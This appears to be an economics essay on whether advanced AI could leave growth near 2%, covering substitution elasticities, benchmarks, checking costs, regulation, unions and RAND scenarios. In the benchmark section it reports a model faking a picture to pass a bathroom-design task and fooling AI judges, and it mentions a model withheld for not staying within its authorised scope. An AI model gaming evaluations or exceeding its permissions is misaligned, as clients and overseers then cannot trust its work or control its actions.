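| σ | Gain below 1.5 times | Gain below 2 times | Gain below 3 times | Gain below 2 times, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 33% | 50% | 67% | Almost all |
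| 0.3 | 25% | 38% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 19% | 28% | 26% |

Suppose thinking work makes up half of all human tasks, in line with Jones and Tonetti's assumption about income. AI could then do about three-quarters of that work if σ is 0.3, or three-fifths if σ is 0.5, and the gain would still be less than twofold. Both shares are more than half, so the scenario passes the test. If σ is 0.7, AI could do less than two-fifths of the thinking work, so the scenario fails.

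There is little room for error. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ between tasks were that high, the limit for a twofold gain would be between 32% of tasks (at 0.45) and 9% (at 0.87). Jones and Tonetti would object that such estimates are upper limits on σ, which is why the dispute over its value matters here. A twofold gain may also be too generous a standard. If it arrived within about 47 years, it would add at least 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is how fast living standards have risen since the industrial revolution.

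The test also assumes an unlimited supply of AI work, which makes it too strict. If AI increased the work going into each task only tenfold, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold. The same paper estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million human-level workers. While AI labour is that scarce, AI can take over a larger share of tasks without changing output much.

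### Would AI research open up the remaining work?

The limits in the table assume that the work AI cannot do stays the same, but AI might do the research that lets it take over more of that work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the weak-link model to AI research to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

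Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If capability improves without efficiency, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

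In this model, people always keep some research tasks. These tasks put a ceiling on research output, and the ceiling depends on the automated share exactly as the gain does in the formula above. But the ceiling rises as the human share shrinks, and if it rises fast enough, progress accelerates without limit even though people are still needed. So a sceptic has to name research tasks that AI cannot do and also show that AI will be slow to learn them.

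To estimate the speed, Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Tadepalli treats AI as able to do every research task shorter than this and none that is longer. Judging by how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the research work people still do.

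Tadepalli then calculates a return for each kind of progress. A return above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, or the ceiling on research output.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations with a return above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy. The firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Tadepalli notes that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction, but they measure how research responds to each kind of progress without deriving that response from a model of tasks.

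The capability estimate is probably the less reliable of the two as a guide to real research. It comes from 96 tasks and assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could hold research back even if AI did all the thinking.

Better AI software would not necessarily transform the rest of the economy. Using a standard estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. They expect a larger effect from a temporary burst of research, which could bring forward the invention of machines that do all other work too. But this burst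 could run short of information if AI has to learn from real economic activity, which grows no faster than the economy.

Patel doubts this shortcut for another reason. He finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to create human-like learning, which people have failed to do for most of a century. He thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years of gradual progress. This is a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't support the claim that the remaining work will stay with people permanently.

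### A world missing from official scenarios

The Government Office for Science offers five scenarios for 2030 to help British officials test their policies. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and people remain better at most cognitive tasks. Limited adoption keeps the economic gains minimal in "Slow Burn", while wider adoption brings modest gains in "Open Frontier".

In two other scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In one, the economy booms and people stay involved in most tasks. In the other, AI pushes people out of most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. In the fifth scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and the economy grows substantially. None of the five combines advanced AI with a largely unchanged economy.

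This is not enough to conclude that the experts involved considered such a world incoherent, given how the scenarios were chosen. The office built its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Some of these combined high AI ability with little use, since AI's ability and how widely people use it were two of the uncertainties. The team removed combinations that seemed implausible, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set largely keeps this approach.

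The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can use them to compare policies. This rules out new British laws reserving work for people, one of the main ways Britain's economy could stay the same. The scenarios end in 2030, which is too early to tell a slow transformation from none.

### What a consistent version must assume

Untransformative AI can withstand these arguments, but only under demanding conditions, which have to hold for decades.

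1. People go on doing at least half of the tasks they do today, and about 80% of them if σ is as high as 0.7. AI could take over more only if it remained scarce or if displaced workers could not move to other work.
2. The tasks people keep include bottleneck work, and σ is below 1. If people keep only accessory work, output can grow with computing power while they carry on as before.
3. The obstacle is more than a high price. Machines cannot do the work at all, or people forbid them to, or computing power and robots stop getting cheaper and more plentiful.
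4. AI research does not remove the technical obstacles, for instance because efficiency improves too slowly or because experiments take too long.
5. People do not become much faster at the work they keep. An AI assistant that let one nurse care for twice as many patients would relieve the shortage of nursing without replacing anybody.
6. If restrictions are what keep the work with people, no large country gains so much by lifting them that the others feel compelled to follow.

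Which condition is hardest to defend depends on the obstacle. If AI cannot do essential work, it is the fourth, because the same AI can do most other thinking work, including much of research. If people refuse to let AI do the work, better technology matters less and the sixth becomes the hardest.

Another reply to the claim that only two futures are plausible is that we know too little to rule out others. If advanced AI would make the world as strange as its supporters say, nobody can be sure that regulators and ordinary jobs would disappear, and it may make sense to keep working on problems that will matter if AI stalls. This is a good argument against certainty and a reasonable basis for hedging, but it does not make an unchanged economy likely. Someone who predicts that AI will revolutionise food science and leave food regulation alone is making two specific forecasts and needs a reason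 for each. If we know so little, we should spread probability over many outcomes. Growth of 2% a year is only one of them, although 150 years of history support it.

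## How much essential work AI cannot do

If σ is 0.3, output will double unless people keep about 62% of the tasks they do today. Laws and customers may reserve some of that work for people. AI may also be unable to do physical work, work that depends on knowledge people pick up on the job, or the work of checking AI's output and taking responsibility for it.

### Physical work

Jones and Tonetti assume that everything a remote worker could do earns a third of national income. Labour earns about 60% in total, so work that needs someone on site would earn a little under half of all wages. That share is based on their assumption rather than a count of jobs, and it includes work such as teaching a class, which requires a person in the room but little handling of objects. Most physical jobs also involve some thinking. A nurse lifts patients and writes up their records, so AI could take over the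 records and leave the lifting to the nurse.

A factory robot can repeat one movement all day because the parts always arrive in the same position. An electrician in an old house finds different wiring behind every wall and has to feel when a screw is about to strip, and a mistake can start a fire. Developers trained language models on an enormous amount of text, but nobody has a comparable record of what people's hands feel and do. Robots still struggle in unstructured settings, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

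The survey treats driverless cars as a notable exception, because companies now run them on a mass scale and their early safety records are promising. Evidently, a physical task that machines could not do for decades can still be automated. But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, on roads with markings and rules, and manufacturers already knew how to build one. A robot that helps an elderly man out of the bath needs capable hands and must work without such markings or rules to guide it.

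General-purpose AI models are also starting to control robots. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's claims for Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released in autumn 2026. Anthropic says the model got robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture, and that it improved even at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, it beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and wiring a house is much harder than unscrewing a bottle cap. But if the same models improve at both office work and controlling robots, AI may be able to do physical work soon after it can do most thinking work.

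Even excellent robots would take time to build. Suppose half the work of the world's 3.6 billion workers is physical and one robot does the work of one person. If factories made a million robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would need about 11 years to make the 1.8 billion required. If production doubled every two years, they would need about 19 years. These assumptions are invented, and the calculation doesn't account for robots that wear out, but it suggests a delay of a decade or two.

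### Tests built from real paid work

Two tests of office work use assignments that professionals were paid for or that represent their normal work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. By late 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and scores had risen roughly linearly over time.

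Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set a much harder test in *Remote Labor Index*. The best AI agent initially succeeded at only 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The freelancers took 29 hours on average, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

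| Date | Best system | Projects completed to a professional standard | Projects failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 84.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 58.7% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November score from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the latest ranking. The second-best model in November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, so the record depends on a single system.

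Some of the improvement comes from a more generous set-up. Agents originally had $30 to spend per project. By July, testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 and 24 hours, gave it more than 30 professional applications, and added a second AI to criticise its drafts. This is a fair way to test what AI can do, but if every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633. At November's success rate and the same budget, the cost would be about $360. The client would also have to work out which projects were acceptable.

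According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The site points out that a percentage cannot keep doubling. The share of projects AI fails is more useful here because it measures the work left to people. That share fell by 40% in about 13 months, mostly after July.

The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on the common prediction that AI will master short tasks before long ones, which Tadepalli assumes in estimating how quickly AI takes over research. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less successful at projects in the index that had taken people longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish digital art that would have taken a person hours. The work AI cannot yet do is therefore scattered across many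 kinds of job, and a process that looks mostly automatable may still contain a short task that needs a person.

### Knowledge learned on the job

Both tests give the AI things a new employee often lacks, such as a clear brief and all the necessary files. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require contact with the client or take months to evaluate. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that even high scores would not mean AI could automate whole digital professions. An experienced accountant knows which client always pays late, which figures the finance director distrusts, and why the firm abandoned last year's method. Often nobody has written this down. Patel thinks current models cannot learn a chore from a few corrections, as the laboratory assistant in his example does.

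*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, offers some indirect evidence of how much this matters. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for other influences, it used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

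Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Part of that rise had other causes, so He and colleagues prefer an estimate that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46. Their estimates of the average effect since adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

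AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This may be because much of the knowledge needed to change old code is known only to the people who have worked on it. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

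Developers also needed time to learn how to use AI. Their output rose by about 12% when they started and had roughly doubled after nine months. Better models arrived in that time, so practice may not explain all of the increase. Still, some apparent limits of AI may be due to users' inexperience, which they can overcome in months.

Companies can also record more of what their employees know. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context about a task. An AI with access to ten years of messages and meeting recordings might reconstruct much of what a long-serving employee knows, though not things nobody ever mentioned. If AI also learns to remember corrections, which Patel expects within five to ten years, it could pick up the rest by working alongside people. Lacking this knowledge limits AI today, but there is no obvious reason why the limit should be permanent.

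In the meantime, people may move towards larger and less self-contained jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. That fits such a shift, although clients who ask for AI may simply have more ambitious projects.

### Checking AI's work

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the need to check AI's output creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find information. A spreadsheet could pass on bad inputs, but it did the arithmetic correctly, and a page found online had the same text as the library copy. AI writes the legal brief or the program itself, and its mistakes can look convincing. In spring 2026, for example, the law firm Sullivan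 & Cromwell filed a court motion with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers caught the error.

Frey calls the time people spend checking AI's drafts a "verification tax", which must be subtracted from the time AI saves on drafting. If checking takes a fraction v of the time the work used to take, even instant drafts can raise output per person by a factor of at most 1/v. For example, if checking takes a quarter as long as the work did, output per person can at most quadruple. The verification tax alone would prevent output per person from doubling only if checking took more than half as long as the work did.

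Frey cites a trial in which AI made experienced programmers about 19% slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. But that trial used tools from early 2025, and in the company that He and colleagues studied, both senior and junior developers became faster. Frey's argument therefore works better for fields where correctness is hard to observe than for software, where developers can run a program to see whether it works.

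#### Checking less

The same company also shows how people can fall behind on checking. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
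| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a written human comment works out to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had kept reviewing changes as closely as before, its output could hardly have grown faster than that. Instead, it let AI do much of the reviewing, and people approved many more changes without comment.

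This did not obviously reduce quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they opened bug fixes after AI-written changes no more often than they opened new features. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They also chose a company unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending, so they consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry. Counting pull requests also doesn't measure the value of the work.

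Developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, often skip checks too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, it may take more effort than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

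#### Can AI check AI?

AI would remove this bottleneck if it could reliably check its own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as many projects from older models as human evaluators did. When the judge then evaluated two newer models, it accepted far too much of their work.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
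|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One assignment asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI judges were poor at using the necessary software. They still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, and adding an AI critic to the process improved the work. So in mid-2026 AI could help improve a draft but could not reliably judge whether it was good enough. The AI judges' main weakness was operating professional software, which the projects also require, so AI will probably get better at checking as it gets better at the work.

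#### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose a check costs c, catches every mistake, and an undetected mistake costs L. The check is worthwhile if

probability of a mistake > c ÷ L.

If a check costs $50 and a mistake costs $10,000, checking is worth the money when AI errs more than 0.5% of the time. If a mistake costs $1 million, the threshold is 0.005%. As AI becomes more reliable, firms will therefore stop checking customer emails long before they stop checking bridge designs. Narayanan found that reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points over two years, which suggests that people will keep checking the most consequential work for some time.

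Somebody also has to answer for mistakes, and even a very capable AI cannot pay damages or lose a licence. But a company can accept liability for thousands of decisions that no employee has read, much as a carmaker is liable for brakes that its managers never inspected. So responsibility requires an owner with money or insurance, but not necessarily human work on each decision, unless a law demands it.

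Frey adds that checking could become a tighter bottleneck. If firms use AI for first drafts and hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, fewer people will develop the expertise to check them. The shortage would take years to appear and would matter most in fields where people still need to check everything.

### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of AI's effect on writing code carries through to the finished product. The study combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's data on AI use. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: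 autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

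They also looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them; the data don't show which. People also have limited time to use apps, and no improvement in software production would change that.

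This is probably the most direct evidence of weak links in AI-assisted work, but it may exaggerate them. A release can include more features than it used to, so the number of releases could understate the growth in finished software. AI may also write longer code for the same result, in which case 17 times as many lines would represent less than 17 times as much work. The marketplace data leave out software that companies write for themselves. An elasticity measured soon after adoption may also rise once firms reorganise, for example by letting AI review most changes.

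### How fast the remaining work could shrink

The scenario can still hold if the amount of work left to people shrinks. The table applies the weak-link formula for gradual automation, assuming that all growth comes from automation. The limit used in the table is 3.5% growth, which is today's 2% plus 1.5 points for an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's.

| σ | Human tasks lost each year at 2% growth | Human tasks lost each year at 3.5% growth | Time for human tasks to halve at 3.5% growth |
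|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 66 years |

The share of freelance projects that AI fails fell about 15 times as fast as the limit for a σ of 0.3. That comparison covers only self-contained remote work and doesn't measure how much work firms let AI do. But it means that if firms handed over thinking work anywhere near as fast as AI is learning to do it, the economy could not stay largely unchanged for long.

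The need for physical work would not be enough to prevent this by itself. If physical work makes up half of all human tasks and σ is 0.3, AI that did all the thinking work would still make the economy 2.7 times as large once office workers had moved into physical jobs. That growth would have to be spread over at least 66 years to add less than 1.5 percentage points a year. If office workers could not move, the economy would become only 1.3 times as large and 20 years would be enough, but half the workforce would have nothing useful to do, which would itself be a major economic change.

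People would therefore also have to keep some of the thinking work, about a quarter of it if σ is 0.3 and two-fifths if σ is 0.5. If the failure rate on the Remote Labor Index kept falling by 40% every 13 months, AI could do three-quarters of the index's projects by autumn 2028. At the pace since July, it would reach that share by autumn 2027. These forecasts rest on only three scores, and the remaining projects may be harder. Even so, self-contained assignments are unlikely to make up much of the thinking work that people would have to keep for decades.

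That leaves undocumented knowledge and checking, and neither seems likely to remain human work that long just because AI can't do it. Companies have strong reasons to record what their employees know, and AI needs fewer checks as it becomes more reliable. The software company's managers relied on AI reviewers before the reviewers had proved as good as people. Firms may be more cautious where mistakes are expensive or hard to see, but a permanent human check probably requires someone with the power to insist on it.

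## How much work people will refuse to hand over, and for how long

If AI learns to do nearly all essential work, the economy can stay largely unchanged only if people stop firms from using it. At a σ of 0.3, people must keep 62% of tasks. If robots become good at physical work, people would have to refuse to hand over that entire 62%. If robots stay bad at it, and physical work makes up half of all tasks, people would have to refuse to hand over only the remaining 12%.

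Lawmakers, customers, workers and AI developers have all refused to hand some work over to AI. So far, most of these refusals have protected much less work than you would expect from the publicity.

### Laws that require a person

CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a group of laws about AI at work on 30 September 2026, saying the state was "putting people at the center". The best known is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely "primarily" on one (the law doesn't define the term), a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

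Having a person review each firing protects very little work. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees fires 50 of them a year and each review takes four hours. The reviews take 200 hours a year, about 0.01% of the company's working time.

The law also doesn't stop the company from firing people because AI now does their jobs. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* points out that the new laws mostly don't deal with replacement. A companion law, SB 951, only requires employers to disclose it. A company that automates a whole department must list the jobs and the type of technology in its layoff notice, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

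Professional licensing protects more work. AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the same day, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from January 2027. They may not let AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. They also may not use AI to guide unlicensed staff through such a function, except trainees working towards a licence. AI may still write notes, send reminders and book appointments. Licensing boards can ask a court to stop violations that amount to practising without a licence, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

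Licensing may hold back growth more by keeping unlicensed people out of protected work than by keeping AI out of it. With help from a good medical AI, an accountant who has lost her job might do much of a nurse's work after a few months of training. The law forbids this, so she has to spend years qualifying or find other work. AI adds much less to output when displaced workers can't move to the work that remains.

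On the other hand, licensing reserves a decision for a licensed person, and that decision may take very little time. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" so that clinicians can use their own judgement. A doctor who now spends 15 minutes on a diagnosis might read and approve an AI's analysis in three. She would keep her job and see five times as many patients, which would remove much of the bottleneck.

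About a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence. If they spend half their time on tasks that only licence holders may do, licensing protects roughly 10% of all work. That is close to the 12% that people would have to refuse to hand over if robots stay bad at physical work, but some licensed work, such as wiring a house, is physical and doesn't count towards the 12%. Work done by judges, police officers, teachers and civil servants could make up the difference. So people could plausibly refuse to hand over enough work if robots stay bad at physical tasks, but if robots get good at them, refusal would have to cover several times as much work as licensing does today.

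The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, lending and education. The overseer must be able to understand the system, override it and stop it. One person can oversee many decisions, so this requirement may preserve little human work. The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

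### Dourado's four sectors

The economist Eli Dourado argued in 2023 that rules hold back housing, health, energy and transport more than a lack of technology does. Many of these rules limit how much anyone may produce, by whatever means, rather than reserving work for people. AI could design an apartment block in an afternoon, and robots might one day build it in a month, but neither helps if the city allows only detached houses on the site. A power line needs permission from the authorities along its route, and a new drug needs trials that take years.

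Such limits would therefore still bind if machines did every task, and however many displaced office workers retrained as builders. Suppose the four sectors make up 40% of the economy, AI makes everything else free and unlimited, and σ is 0.3. If people can move into the four sectors and expand them, the economy becomes 3.7 times as large. If rules freeze the sectors' output, it becomes only about 1.5 times as large. Spread over 30 years, this smaller increase adds about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth, just under the 1.5 points that would match the industrial revolution. The 40% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that AI could be untransformative for the reasons Dourado gives even if it faces no restrictions in most of the economy.

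The argument is weakest in assuming that these sectors will stay frozen, because their rules do change, partly in response to painful shortages. In 2025, after decades of rising rents, California overrode local limits on apartment buildings near major public transport stops. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities. If everything except housing and health care became nearly free, voters would have a much stronger reason to ask why those two had not. Dourado's sectors look like good candidates for holding AI back for 10 or 20 years, but it is harder to see why they would stay frozen for 50.

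In a planning dispute, a developer could use AI to prepare an environmental review in a day, and the neighbours could use it to write a thousand detailed objections. The net effect on approval times probably depends on whether the law makes officials answer every objection.

### What buyers will pay for a person

Even without a law, customers can keep work for people by choosing relational goods, which appeal partly because a human provides them. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and people still watch human tournaments.

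Experiments find a limited preference for human work over AI work. In a 2019 paper on resistance to medical AI, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a human would make the diagnosis and about 27% when a computer would, although the students had been told the two were equally accurate. The resistance faded when AI only supported a doctor's decision. Horton, White and Iyengar found in 2023 that people valued pictures less when they were labeled as AI-made, even when people could not tell the pictures from human work.

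In both experiments, people chose between products of similar quality, and the assessment was free either way. If AI becomes better and much cheaper, buyers who want a person will have to pay more for lower quality. People who prefer a person when the options are otherwise similar may not choose one who costs $50 an hour more.

Another new law, California's AB 1609, will soon provide a larger test. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request during business hours, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Customers pay nothing extra, so the number who ask will show how many prefer a person when it's free. If few ask as chatbots get better, it would be hard to believe that many would pay for a person.

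#### Would relational goods slow growth?

When people spend money on human company and human skill, they have less to spend on machine-made goods. This spending keeps people employed, but it slows growth only if human services make up most of the economy.

Suppose machine-made goods become 20% more plentiful per worker each year, while human services don't improve. Overall growth is then roughly 20% times the share of spending that goes to machine-made goods. If human services take half of all spending, growth is 10% a year. Growth falls to 2% only if human services take 90% of spending.

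The Baumol effect pushes spending in that direction because human services become relatively more expensive every year. How much richer people get along the way depends on where the economy starts. The figures below are simple arithmetic, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between human services and everything else.

| Share of spending on human services at the start | Time until the share reaches 90% | Size of the economy by then |
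|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 years | 23 times today's |
| 25% | 24 years | 6 times |
| 50% | 16 years | 2.3 times |

Relational goods could therefore return growth to 2%, but usually only after a transformation. They could prevent one only if about half of all spending already went to services that people insist on getting from a person. Education, health care, childcare and restaurants together take a large share of spending, but much of it pays for buildings, drugs, food and paperwork, and hardly anyone cares who did that work. If relational goods are mostly what Restrepo calls accessory work, they don't hold back output at all.

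Unlike other kinds of refusal, a preference for human workers doesn't become less affordable as people get richer. If wages triple, an hour with a human tutor costs three times as much, but the average customer also earns three times as much. Buyers who want a person can keep paying for one indefinitely, provided wages keep pace with output.

### Workers who can stop the work

In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike and closed the ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days. Automation was one of the main issues. In February 2025 members of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a six-year contract that raises wages by 62%, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and gives workers job guarantees when employers bring in partly automated cranes.

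The dockworkers make up less than 0.03% of the US labour force, but they handle a large part of the country's trade. This is the weak-link argument at the scale of a single industry, because a small group can hold up something much larger. The dockworkers also have leverage because a port cannot move abroad. Rotterdam has had automated container terminals since the 1990s, but a ship in New Jersey still has to be unloaded there.

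Few workers have as much power to resist automation as dockworkers. Only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and a strike by copywriters or bookkeepers would mostly encourage their employers to try AI sooner. Even dockworkers can threaten to stop the port only while it needs them, so their power shrinks as machines improve. Their contract expires in 2030, and they will have to win the ban again when machines are better able to replace them.

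Unions may also drop their opposition to automation in exchange for compensation. In 1960 dockworkers on the West Coast accepted mechanisation in return for guaranteed pay and early retirement. If automation makes a port much more profitable, its owners can afford a generous offer.

Nurses have combined the two methods. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and its members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI while the bill awaited the governor's signature, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). A law lasts longer than a contract and still applies when a strike would no longer work.

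### Developers who hold back a model

An AI developer can stop everyone from handing work to a model by not releasing it. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A developer that refuses to release a model withholds it from every task at once, but probably not for long. If the model is unsafe, the developer has a strong incentive to fix the problem and then sell the model. Meanwhile, it keeps selling its older models, and its rivals keep working on theirs. Withholding models would keep economic growth near its old rate for decades only if every capable developer in the world kept doing it, including those that publish their models for anyone to run. That is hard to imagine unless governments enforced it.

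### What refusing would cost

RAND has estimated the price of the most sweeping refusal, keeping all AI as a tool. Its model follows an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions. In "Tool World", AI is "never allowed (or never able)" to replace a worker or researcher fully. In "Agent World", AI can replace anyone, and firms can make as many copies as their computers can run. Output in Agent World is

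Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

where K is machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and RAND tries values of ω from 1 to 10. In Tool World, N is zero.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought. RAND assumes firms spend between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on it each year, and its price falls 15% a year until it reaches 1% of today's level. Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, each at least as well as a person. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, the agents also become able to multiply faster as computing gets cheaper.

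RAND ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 times |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 times |

On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few runs with extremely fast growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.65 times. Even then, a country that kept AI as a tool would give up around 40% of the income it could have had in 2045.

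Tool World is a good description of untransformative AI, but its growth of 2% a year is little evidence for the scenario, because the model more or less assumes that result. In the model, AI tools raise output only by speeding up research, so a tool that lets an accountant finish her work in half the time adds nothing directly. If tools also made every worker 20% more productive over the 20 years, Tool World would grow by about 2.9% a year.

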